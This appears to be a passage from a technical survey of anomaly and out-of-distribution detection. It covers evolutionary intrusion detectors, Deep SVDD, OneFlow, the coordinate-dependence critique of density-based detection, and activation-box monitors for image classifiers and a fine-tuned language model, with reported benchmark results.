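Across the five days, the 39% threshold detected 96.6% to 99.9% of attack packets, with false alarm rates between 14.5% and 16.6%. Attacks made up 0.75% of the week's 7.2 million packets, so these rates imply about 1.1 million false alarms, or roughly 20 for every attack packet detected. Evolution also used labelled attacks from the same traffic, so the results do not show how well the method would work with normal data alone.

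In *A Hybrid Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm for Anomaly Intrusion Detection*, Akyazı and Uyar (2010) improved the algorithm and reported a true positive rate of almost 100% and a false positive rate of 0% on the 1999 data. Haag and colleagues call a missed attack a "false positive", so the 0% means no false alarms only if Akyazı and Uyar used the standard definition.

### Pareto search against a weighted sum

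Neither Curry and Heywood nor Haag and colleagues compared their algorithm with a version that used one weighted score. In principle, a weighted sum can miss useful solutions. Suppose one detector has a false alarm rate of 2% and accepts 20% of the input space, a second has a rate of 6% and accepts 16%, and a third has a rate of 12% and accepts 4%. All three are on the Pareto front, but no choice of weights makes the second detector the best. A user who tolerates up to 8% false alarms would want the second detector, but the first is the only one within that limit that a weighted sum could select.

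For these two objectives, though, the user can do better by combining the other two detectors. Using the first for a random 40% of inputs and the third for the rest gives a false alarm rate of 8% and misses 10.4% of uniformly distributed anomalies. If the search can choose any region, this problem does not arise, because each minimum-volume set minimises the weighted sum for some weight $\rho$ on volume. Combining detectors does not help with an objective such as program size, because the user has to store both programs.

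Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, calculated how much of a Pareto front weighted sums miss. For a large random set of solutions scored on $d$ criteria, under mild conditions, the expected share that no non-negative weights can find is at least

$$\frac{d-1}{4d-2}.$$

This fraction is one sixth for two criteria and approaches one quarter as the number of criteria grows. The theorem concerns only how many solutions are missed, not how much worse the remaining ones are.

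Hsiao and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. They measured the differences between pairs of inputs on several criteria, such as a pedestrian's walking speed and the shape of their path. Their method sorts pairs of training points into successive Pareto fronts. It gives a new input a high anomaly score if the pairs it forms with its nearest neighbours fall in the later fronts, where differences are large. The other methods use a weighted sum of the differences. The table shows the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input.

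| Method in Hsiao and colleagues | Simulated data, median weights | Simulated data, best weights | Pedestrians, median weights | Pedestrians, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto fronts (no weights) | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Distance to a near neighbour | 0.749 | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.918 |
| Local density | 0.749 | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.952 |
| One-class SVM | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.679 | 0.910 |

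The Pareto method did much better than the other methods when they used typical weights, but only slightly better than most of them when they used the best weights. On the pedestrian data, local density with the best weights beat it. The Pareto method's main advantage was therefore that it needed no weights, which are hard to choose without labelled anomalies. This is only indirect evidence about training, because the criteria measured differences between inputs, not the quality of a detector.

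*Genetic Programming for Classification with Unbalanced Data* compares single-objective and multi-objective training on labelled examples of a common class and a rare one. The multi-objective method treats accuracy on each class as a separate objective. One multi-objective run produced a set of classifiers that did as well as those from several single-objective runs, and sometimes better. With only normal data, artificial outliers would have to replace the rare class, and the choice among the resulting detectors would depend on how closely those outliers resembled real anomalies.

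## Spheres in a learned space: Deep SVDD and OneFlow

Kernel SVDD fits its sphere in a feature space that the kernel fixes before training. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) replace the kernel with a neural network and train it to map normal data into a small sphere. They designed this method, Deep SVDD, for data such as images, where good features are hard to choose by hand and large training sets make kernels slow.

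### Pulling normal data towards one point

Write $\phi(x)$ for the network's output and $c$ for a fixed centre in the output space. The simpler version, One-Class Deep SVDD, minimises the average squared distance from the centre:

$$\min_{W}\; \frac1N\sum_i \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert^2.$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and the last term discourages large weights. The soft-boundary version also has a radius $R$, and penalises only the points outside it:

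$$\min_{R,\,W}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_i\max\{0,\ \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2-R^2\}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert^2.$$

As in kernel SVDD, $\nu$ limits the fraction of training points outside the sphere.

Ruff and colleagues first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. They copy the weights of its compressing half into the Deep SVDD network, run training data through once, and fix $c$ at the average output. Training then adjusts the weights to pull the outputs towards $c$. In the soft-boundary version, they update the radius after every five passes through the data. The finished detector scores an input by its squared distance from $c$ and stores no training points.

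To bring normal inputs together, the network has to discard their differences and keep what they have in common. The hope is that anomalies lack these common properties and land further away. But neither objective contains a term for anomalies or unseen regions, so training does not check this.

### Collapse

Apart from the penalty on weights, both objectives reach their minimum when the network maps every input to $c$. The radius is then zero, every input has a score of zero, and the detector accepts all of input space. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. They prove that it can happen in three ways, and they restrict the design to prevent each one:

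- If training can move the centre, it can set all weights to zero, so that every input gives the same output, and move $c$ there. The centre must therefore stay fixed, away from the output of the all-zero network.
- A bias term is a constant that a layer adds whatever the input is. If a layer's other weights are zero, later layers can turn its biases into $c$. The network must therefore have no bias terms.
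- A bounded activation function, such as one that levels off at 1, can give almost the same value for every input if the weights are large enough, and so act as a bias. The network should use unbounded functions, such as $\max(0,z)$.

These restrictions may make the network learn worse features, because it cannot use biases. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) replaces the restrictions with two penalties. One is based on injecting random noise, and the other penalises outputs that vary too little within a batch of training data.

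### A tiny sphere that accepts almost everything

Even without collapse, the sphere may correspond to a large part of input space. For example, suppose the input space is the unit square and normal data is spread evenly over the box where both features are between 0.2 and 0.4. The network is linear, with one output, no bias and $c=1$. Ignoring the penalty on weights, the best network outputs $1.64(x_1+x_2)$. The smallest sphere around $c$ that holds the whole box accepts every input whose features sum to between 0.4 and 0.82. These inputs fill 26% of the square, while the box fills only 4%.

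With many features, the mismatch can be far worse. Suppose every normal image has 784 pixels, at least one of which is white, with a value of 1. A network can output the largest pixel value without biases, because $\max(a,b)=b+\max(0,a-b)$ for any two pixels $a$ and $b$. With $c=1$, this network obeys all three restrictions and maps every normal image exactly to the centre. But in an image of random pixels, the largest value exceeds 0.99 with probability $1-0.99^{784}$, so a sphere of radius 0.01 accepts 99.96% of input space.

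This happens because the map is not invertible. Many inputs share the same output, and the detector accepts every input that has the same output as a normal image. If the network has biases, a sphere of any radius can accept the whole cube. Without biases, doubling an input doubles the output, which limits the accepted volume, but the example shows that this limit is useless with hundreds of features. For handwritten digits, Ruff and colleagues used a network that reduces 784 pixels to 32 outputs, so it could not be invertible.

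The sphere can also contain empty space. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Deep SVDD pulls outputs towards the centre without making them fill the sphere evenly. It shows an example with a large empty area inside the sphere, where an anomaly could land and be classified as normal.

In practice, Deep SVDD starts from an autoencoder's weights, which preserve much of the information in the images, and its training stops at a local minimum. The method's success probably depends on these starting weights as well as on its objective.

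### OneFlow ties the sphere to input volume

*OneFlow* (Maziarka, Śmieja and colleagues, 2020) uses a normalising flow $f$, an invertible network with as many outputs as inputs, to find the minimum-volume set that holds a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the normal data, usually 95%. The accepted region $U$ is the set of inputs that $f$ maps into a sphere of radius $r$ around the origin.

Invertibility alone does not make a small sphere correspond to a small region. Multiplying every input by 0.01 is invertible, and it shrinks any region without excluding anything. The absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of $f$ at $x$ measures how much the network enlarges a small volume around $x$. OneFlow requires this factor to have the same value $\kappa$ everywhere. In $D$ dimensions, the accepted volume is then

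$$\mathrm{vol}(U)=\frac{V_D\,r^D}{\kappa},$$

where $V_D$ is the volume of a sphere of radius 1.

A type of network called NICE meets this condition. Each layer splits the features into two groups, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a$ and $b+m(a)$, where $m$ can be any neural network, with or without biases. Subtracting $m(a)$ reverses the step. The layer preserves volume because it shifts $b$ by an amount that depends only on $a$, like sliding the cards in a deck sideways. Rescaling the features by constants then sets $\kappa$.

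OneFlow minimises the logarithm of the accepted volume,

$$\log V_D + D\log R_\alpha-\log\kappa,$$

where $R_\alpha$ is the radius that holds a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the training data. Suppose that with two features the network shrinks all its outputs by a factor of 10. The radius term falls by $2\log 10$, but $\kappa$ falls by a factor of 100, so the last term rises by the same amount. Collapse therefore brings no benefit. The same group also used this kind of network with the original SVDD loss. Sendera, Śmieja and colleagues (2021), in *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection*, divide the outputs by $\kappa^{1/D}$, which makes volumes equal in the two spaces.

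### Training on the points near the boundary

The simplest estimate of $R_\alpha$ would sort the distances in a batch and take the one at the 95th percentile. Each training step would then depend on a single point. OneFlow instead uses the Bernstein estimator, a weighted average of all the distances:

$$R_\alpha=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,r_{(k)}.$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest of the $n$ distances. Its weight $w_k$ is the probability of exactly $k-1$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. In a batch of 1,000 with $\alpha=5\%$, nearly all the weight falls on points ranked from about 30th to 72nd. Only points near the boundary influence training, much like the support vectors in SVDD.

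The usual way to train a flow is to maximise the likelihood of the training data, assuming that the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, prove that when $\kappa$ is constant, this is the same as minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_i\lVert f(x_i)-c\rVert^2-\log\kappa.$$

This is the One-Class Deep SVDD objective with a different second term, which prevents collapse by penalising a small $\kappa$. If the network can freely rescale its outputs, the formula reduces to $D$ times the logarithm of the root-mean-square distance, measured after rescaling to $\kappa=1$. OneFlow replaces the root-mean-square distance with the 95th-percentile distance, so only training points near the boundary affect its objective, rather than all of them.

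This difference matters when normal data form groups of unequal size. Maziarka and colleagues tested OneFlow and a likelihood-trained flow on a data set with 98% of its points in one cluster and 2% in another. OneFlow rejected the small cluster entirely, while the likelihood-trained flow accepted a few of its points. Rejecting the small cluster is right if it is contamination, but causes false alarms if it is a rare kind of normal behaviour.

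Both methods are limited in the shapes they can represent. A sphere is a single piece without holes, and so is any region that a continuous invertible map produces from it. On ring-shaped data, the likelihood-trained flow produced a long, jagged boundary that cut towards the empty centre, while OneFlow's boundary was short and left out points on the ring's outer edge.

OneFlow can also overfit. A finite set of points has no volume, so only the network's limited flexibility stops its volume-preserving map from bringing all the training points arbitrarily close to the centre. If the map did this, the accepted region would consist of thin threads through the training data, and the detector would flag most new normal inputs.

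Maziarka and colleagues found that more flexible flows did worse than NICE. On handwritten digits, the average AUC (the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input) was 96.4% with NICE, but 89.5% and 68.3% with two more sophisticated flows. They suspect that these flows are too complex for the task. The Jacobian also varies in these flows, so OneFlow has to estimate volume from random points. The estimate alone does not explain the drop, because a variant of OneFlow with a varying Jacobian scored as well as the standard one.

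### The original scores and newer results

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by training on one class of images and treating the other nine classes as anomalies. On the MNIST digits, One-Class Deep SVDD had an average AUC of 94.8%, compared with 91.3% for kernel SVDD. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, both averaged 64.8%. Ruff and colleagues gave kernel SVDD a small advantage by using some labelled test images to choose its kernel width. They also tested detection of stop signs altered to fool a classifier. Deep SVDD scored 80.3% and an autoencoder 79.1%, but the test included only 20 altered signs.

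The table shows results from *OneFlow*. The first two columns give average AUC on image sets, one of which, Fashion-MNIST, contains images of clothing. The last two give the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Method in Maziarka and colleagues | MNIST, AUC | Fashion-MNIST, AUC | Thyroid, F1 | KDD Cup, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 96.0% | 92.8% | 0.389 | 0.795 |
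| Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 84.7% | 0.699 | 0.698 |
| NICE, trained for likelihood | 95.3% | 88.7% | 0.699 | 0.665 |
| OneFlow | 96.4% | 92.2% | 0.763 | 0.970 |

OneFlow beat Deep SVDD everywhere, but on images it was only about as good as the much older one-class SVM. It also lost its advantage over likelihood training on eight other data sets, where the training data included the anomalies. Its AUC averaged 80.1% there, compared with 87.4% for the likelihood-trained version.

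Two papers compare anomaly detectors on the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench: *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) and *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average AUC.

| Method | Kim and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 65.6% | 79.6% |
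| Deep SVDD | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| NICE, trained for likelihood | 85.8% | not tested |
| Untrained network with an ellipsoid | not tested | 86.4% |

The order of the first two methods differs between the studies, probably because of differences in scaling and settings. Kim and colleagues chose the configuration of each method that maximised its average AUC, which requires labelled anomalies. Yi and colleagues mostly used default or published settings. Neither study tested OneFlow, but the method most similar to it, NICE trained for likelihood, ranked first of the 14 in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

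Yi and colleagues got a more surprising result with an untrained network. They pass each input through one layer of random weights, which produces 512 outputs, and score it by its Mahalanobis distance from the average normal output. This measure divides the distance in each direction by how much normal outputs vary in that direction, which gives an ellipsoid in the space of outputs. The method beat Deep SVDD by almost 12 percentage points and matched the best trained methods. This shows that a network can separate many anomalies without learning anything about normal data. It does not prove that Deep SVDD's training does harm, because the two methods also use different scoring rules.

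Learned features still help on photographs of industrial parts. The untrained approach reached 92.9% on the MVTec AD collection, while the best methods based on large pretrained networks reached 99.2%. Systems for detecting defects in such parts often use flows, usually with a varying Jacobian. Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced these flows with constant-Jacobian ones in three existing systems and got consistently better and more stable results on MVTec AD and a second collection.

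### Volume depends on the coordinates

OneFlow measures volume in input space, and that volume depends on the coordinates chosen for the inputs. Suppose normal data have a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $2x$. The shortest interval that holds half the data runs from 0.707 to 1, a length of 0.293.

If we record the same data as $y=x^2$, the density is uniform, so every interval of length 0.5 between 0 and 1 holds half the data, and no shorter interval does. The first detector's interval becomes 0.5 to 1 in $y$. The interval from 0 to 0.5 is just as short and holds as much data, but it accepts exactly the inputs that the first detector rejects.

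In the coordinate $z=x^4$, the density is highest near zero, and the shortest interval that holds half the data runs from 0 to 0.25. That interval corresponds to $x$ between 0 and 0.707, so the best detector for $z$ reverses every decision of the best detector for $x$. Both coordinates contain the same information, and both detectors have a false alarm rate of 50%.

An invertible change of coordinates $f$ divides the density at $x$ by the absolute value of $f$'s Jacobian determinant at $x$. If the determinant is constant, all densities change by the same factor and keep their order. Converting metres to feet therefore doesn't affect which inputs are anomalous, but taking a logarithm can. OneFlow's network cannot change the order of the densities, but that order still depends on the coordinates the designer used for the input.

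### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use this rule to make a general objection to density-based detection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They argue that whether an event is anomalous should depend on the event, not on how someone records it. A detector with unlimited data and a perfect model should therefore classify the event the same way after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Detectors that flag low density violate this principle, however accurate their density estimates are.

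For a density that is positive everywhere on a convex region, they prove how far the violation can go. Some change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so that every input looks equally normal. Another changes only one coordinate and can give the inputs almost any densities. Fixing the final distribution in advance, for example as a Gaussian, does not prevent the problem. With two or more features, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. A network that maps normal data perfectly onto a Gaussian could therefore put a given anomaly at the centre or far from it.

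The problem can also arise in coordinates that nobody designed to cause it. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints a far smaller share for white, apparently by mistake, since that share would contradict its densities.) The black pixels occupy 1,000 times as much volume in colour space as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the grey ones have a density of 0.0001. A density detector flags only the grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones.

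As a remedy, they propose dividing the density of normal data by a background density, which describes where anomalies are likely to fall. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the example with density $2x$, anomalies that are uniform in $x$ have density $1/(2\sqrt y)$ in $y$. Normal data have density 1 in $y$, so the ratio is $2\sqrt y$, which equals $2x$, and both coordinates give the same detector. The background density is the reference measure $\mu$, which Steinwart and colleagues had already made part of the definition of an anomaly.

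### Replies to the argument

One reply is that real failures come from bad density estimates. In a well-known case, flows trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs. Kim and colleagues cite an AUC of 6.4% for one such flow, far worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the distributions of photographs and house numbers do not overlap, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the two distributions overlap, so a perfect model would give both kinds of image a positive density.

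Kim and colleagues reply with evidence from 47 tabular datasets. The likelihood-trained flow did worse than guessing on only one, and most other methods also did worse than guessing on that dataset. The researchers attribute the flow's worse performance on images to images having more dimensions and strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. When they reduced images to fewer components, the failure became less severe. With CIFAR-100 photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, AUC rose from 8% with 1,024 components to 35% with 30.

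This evidence is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's proofs, which rule out a guarantee that density will identify anomalies but do not establish how often it does. People usually record measurements in units that suit their purpose, so low density in those units is often a reasonable sign of an anomaly. The evidence does not show that the same is true of coordinates learned by a network.

Physicists who search for unknown particles have largely accepted the objection. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) shows that a change of coordinates can turn low densities into high ones, and *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) treats this dependence on coordinates as an inherent limitation of outlier detection. Both papers identify an advantage in likelihood ratios, although the earlier one adds that a good choice of coordinates may still help in practice.

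The ratio still depends on the choice of coordinates if its background distribution does. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) notes that the usual ways of generating a background distribution often reintroduce this dependence. For example, one way is to add random noise to the normal data, but adding noise of a fixed size to $x$ gives a different background from adding it to $x^2$.

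## Boxes around a neural network's internal activations

An image classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4 will still assign a 7 to one of those five classes, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag such inputs, which come from outside the training distribution. Deep SVDD and OneFlow train a network specifically for detection. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead leaves an existing classifier unchanged and checks whether its activations stay within the ranges they had on training data.

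An activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each input into a point in 40 dimensions. The boxes enclose normal data in this activation space, whereas González's evolved boxes covered the empty part of input space.

### From training data to boxes

To build a monitor for one layer, Henzinger and colleagues run the training data through the network and collect the activations of every input it classifies correctly. They group each class's activations with k-means clustering, adding clusters until another one improves the fit by less than a threshold $\tau$. For each cluster $C$, they then record the lowest and highest value of every neuron, which gives the box

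$$B(C)=\prod_{j}\Bigl[\min_{v\in C} v_j,\ \max_{v\in C} v_j\Bigr].$$

For each new input, the monitor checks only the boxes of the class the network predicts. It accepts the prediction if the activations lie in at least one of those boxes, and otherwise raises a warning.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons. Five training inputs of one class fall into two clusters. The activations are (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5) in the first cluster, and (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) in the second.

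| Box | First neuron | Second neuron | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all five points | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.72 |
| First cluster | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Second cluster | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.04 |

The single box covers eight times the area of the two small ones. It would accept a new input with activations (0.8, 0.8), although no training input activated both neurons strongly at once. With the two small boxes, the monitor would raise a warning for that input.

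This kind of monitor can detect an anomaly only if the anomaly produces unusual activations in the network. Even a tiny box may correspond to a large part of input space, as with Deep SVDD's sphere.

### Cheap checks and formal proofs

Checking an input against a box takes at most two comparisons per neuron, and storing the box takes two numbers per neuron, however many training inputs it encloses. Henzinger and colleagues monitored four layers of a digit classifier on 10,000 test images in about two seconds. An earlier method, which stores the on/off patterns of the neurons as a logical formula, took 17 seconds for one layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

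Boxes also suit formal verification. According to the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a second group working on verification arrived at the same idea independently. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove that a driving network developed by Audi would never give certain dangerous outputs. A proof covering every possible image must handle millions of pixels, and it usually fails on images of noise that no camera would record.

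They therefore start the proof at a late layer, assume that the activations there stay within the ranges seen in training, and try to prove that no point within those ranges leads to a dangerous output. Standard solvers can handle a box because it is a list of linear inequalities. The monitor checks the assumption while the car is driving, and if it gives a warning, the proof does not apply to the current image.

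In this way they proved that the network would not suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it would never suggest going straight ahead there. The guarantee also depends on a second trained network, which detects whether the road bends right and may be wrong.

### Tests with held-out classes

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They trained each classifier on the first $k$ classes, with $k$ ranging from two to one less than the total, then tested it on all the classes. According to the slides for *Outside the Box* (2020), they monitored 283 to 826 neurons in the last four or five layers for the first three data sets, and a single layer of 84 neurons for the traffic signs.

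They judge the boxes effective at detecting new classes, but they show detection and false alarm rates only in bar charts, not as numbers. They also count every warning about a wrong prediction as a detection, even if the input belongs to a known class. This could matter on CIFAR-10, where some of the classifiers correctly classified only 71% of test images from known classes.

For comparison, they tried rejecting any prediction to which the network gave a probability below 0.9 or 0.99. This rule performed poorly when there were few known classes. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, a network with three known classes tended to give its predictions a probability close to 1 for unknown images as well as known ones.

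A second version of the test extended the boxes to include the known classes' test images, then tested on the same images. This necessarily eliminated false alarms, because the monitor accepts every correctly classified input that went into its boxes. The effect on detection of unknown classes is more informative. Detection often barely changed, so the boxes could grow to hold the new images of known classes without taking in many images of unknown ones.

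The choice of layer had a large effect. On MNIST with many known digits, the last hidden layer alone was enough. With few known digits, the monitor detected more novelties when several layers had to accept an input than when it used any single layer. A network that only has to separate two digits probably captures little of what distinguishes the other eight, so each layer gives the monitor less information. Wu and colleagues found that the output layer worked best for MNIST, but the fourth layer from the end usually worked best for Fashion-MNIST, and they know of no general rule for choosing a layer.

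Henzinger and colleagues also compared boxes with spheres and "octagons", which are boxes with extra limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. Spheres were too coarse because a sphere has the same radius for every neuron, while the neurons' ranges differ. An octagon always lies inside the box around the same points, so it catches at least as many anomalies and raises at least as many false alarms. Boxes in four layers caught more anomalies than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The accuracy comparison favours boxes because they were used in more layers, but the comparison of running time is fair. For 40 neurons, an octagon has 3,200 limits, compared with 80 for a box.

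### How finely to divide the data

More clusters leave less empty space inside the boxes, but each box then rests on fewer training points. If a box encloses $m$ points and its $d$ neurons vary independently, the probability that a new input from the same cluster falls outside it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{m+1}\right)^{d},$$

because on each neuron the new input is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ values, and only the lowest and highest ranks are outside the range. With 6,000 training inputs and 40 neurons, a single box gives a false alarm rate of 1.3%. Ten clusters of 600 raise it to 12.5%. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers these figures, but the direction is the same.

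The traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so Henzinger and colleagues used a higher $\tau$ to get fewer clusters and enlarged every box by 10%. On MNIST with five known digits, an enlargement of 9% was enough to remove every false alarm. A designer can find this figure using only held-out images of the known classes.

Lengthening each side of a 40-dimensional box by 9% multiplies its volume by about 31. Enlarging by a percentage also has no effect on the range of a neuron that was 0 on every training input in the cluster, because that range has no width, so any positive activation of the neuron will still raise a warning. Adding a small constant to each limit, as the 2023 tutorial describes, avoids this.

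Wu and colleagues propose measuring how closely the small boxes fit by dividing the large box into a grid, with as many intervals per neuron as there are training points. The "clustering coverage" is the share of grid cells that the small boxes touch. In the example with five points, the grid has 25 cells. One small box touches four cells and the other touches three, so the coverage is 28%. The small boxes fill only 12.5% of the large box's area, but the measure is higher because it counts cells that a box only partly fills.

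Coverage helps narrow the search for $\tau$. Wu and colleagues found that coverage hardly changes when $\tau$ is close to 0 or 1, so a designer can concentrate on the values in between. But low coverage is not good in itself, because a cluster with one point has a box of zero volume, which accepts only an exact repeat of that point's activations.

Wu and colleagues tested 480 monitors on an MNIST classifier, using clothing images as anomalies. False alarms were rare, but the monitors missed many anomalies, even though clothing looks nothing like digits. Lowering $\tau$ reduced the misses, and in most cases false alarms started to rise only when $\tau$ fell below about 0.1. For four of the ten classes, changing $\tau$ made no difference. They therefore recommend setting $\tau$ separately for each class. However, finding the best value by counting missed anomalies requires examples of anomalies.

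Their monitor also builds boxes around the activations of training inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input's activations fall in both kinds of box, the monitor reports the result as uncertain. Frequent uncertain results mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network itself does not separate inputs it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

### Correlations and empty corners

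A box limits each neuron separately, so it cannot represent a relationship between neurons. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 on the training data but never differ by more than 0.1. The box accepts the whole unit square, including (0.9, 0.1), but the training data lie within a diagonal band with an area of 0.19.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues had this problem when plain boxes were too coarse for their proofs. In some cases they also recorded the lowest and highest difference between each neuron's activation and that of the next neuron in the layer, which would reduce the accepted area in this example from 1 to 0.19. For 40 neurons this adds only 78 limits. But the order of neurons in a layer is often arbitrary, so two strongly correlated neurons may not be next to each other.

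*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines the corners of a box, where every neuron is close to its lowest or highest training value. A box over 40 neurons has $2^{40}$ corners, or about 1.1 trillion. The 60,000 MNIST training images can occupy at most 60,000 of them, so almost every corner is empty, but the monitor accepts activations that fall in any of them.

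Researchers took ten points from each of 1,000 empty corners and passed them through the remaining layers of a digit classifier. The classifier gave many of these points a confident label. The researchers then retrained only the later layers to give all ten digits equal probability at such points. This fixed the problem, and test accuracy stayed at 98.8%.

Empty corners are harmful only if some input can produce activations inside them. Cheng, Wu and colleagues altered an image of a 1 until its activations fell in an empty corner and the network classified it as a 4. Such images were hard to find when the corners were narrow, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

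### Boxes on a fine-tuned language model

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) apply clustered boxes to a language model in *LoRA-BAM*. They fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical exam questions using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the original network. The monitor uses the 32 numbers that one of these matrices produces for each question to flag questions from outside medicine.

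Tight boxes would reject many reworded medical questions, so the method widens each side by $\Delta$ times that feature's standard deviation within the cluster. With $\Delta=0.2$, the monitor still rejected 64% of reworded medical questions. With $\Delta=1$, it rejected 9%, but its detection of law questions fell from 92% to 55%.

Wu, Duan and colleagues then added a fine-tuning penalty that keeps a question and its paraphrase close together in these 32 dimensions. The table shows the share of questions rejected. The comparison method fits a single ellipsoid, using Mahalanobis distance.

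| Questions | Boxes, ordinary fine-tuning ($\Delta=1$) | Ellipsoid, ordinary fine-tuning | Boxes, with paraphrase penalty | Ellipsoid, with paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, reworded | 9% | 6% | 3% | 7% |
| Anatomy | 22% | 24% | 55% | 25% |
| Biology | 34% | 52% | 58% | 49% |
| Nutrition | 39% | 35% | 91% | 35% |
| Law | 55% | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Computer science | 54% | 97% | 84% | 77% |

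After ordinary fine-tuning, the boxes did worse than the ellipsoid on every subject except nutrition, and raised more false alarms, so the improvement comes from combining boxes with the new penalty. Each subject had only 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. It is also debatable whether a medical model should reject questions about anatomy.

### Counting broken limits

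A yes-or-no test becomes impractical when a monitor watches hundreds of neurons, because nearly every ordinary input will break some limit. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) instead score an input by counting the values that fall outside their range, using whichever of the predicted class's boxes gives the lowest count. A second version adds up how far outside the values fall.

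The method also monitors convolutional layers, where each channel applies the same filter at every position in an image. For each channel, it records the lowest and highest activations and the share of positions where the activation is positive. Shifting an object within the image changes these values much less than it changes the individual activations.

The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which gives 22 clusters of about 23 images. The network's second-to-last layer has 512 neurons. If these varied independently, an ordinary input would fall outside its own cluster's box limits for about 43 of them, so falling outside the limits for a single neuron would be no evidence of an anomaly.

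Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their scores with 11 other methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. "Far" anomalies come from very different image collections, such as house numbers or textures, and "near" ones show objects similar to the known classes. The table gives AUC. The weighted version averages the counts for all classes, using the classifier's probabilities as weights.

| Known classes and anomalies | Box count | Box count, weighted | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the 11 |
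|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 88.0% | 88.7% | 82.4% | 69.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 91.8% | 95.1% | 90.2% | 74.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 75.5% | 78.6% | 71.1% | 55.4% | 81.4% |

The boxes outperform other methods most clearly on far anomalies for CIFAR-100. On near anomalies, they roughly match the best method for CIFAR-10 and do somewhat worse than the best method on the other two data sets. They do better on near anomalies with transformers, a different type of network. With ImageNet-1K as the known data, the weighted count reached 82.3% and 83.0% on two transformers, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best other method on each.

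Using boxes also takes less memory than storing every training point for a nearest-neighbour search. Replacing 500 points per class with 22 boxes reduces the amount of stored numbers to about one eleventh for the same neurons.

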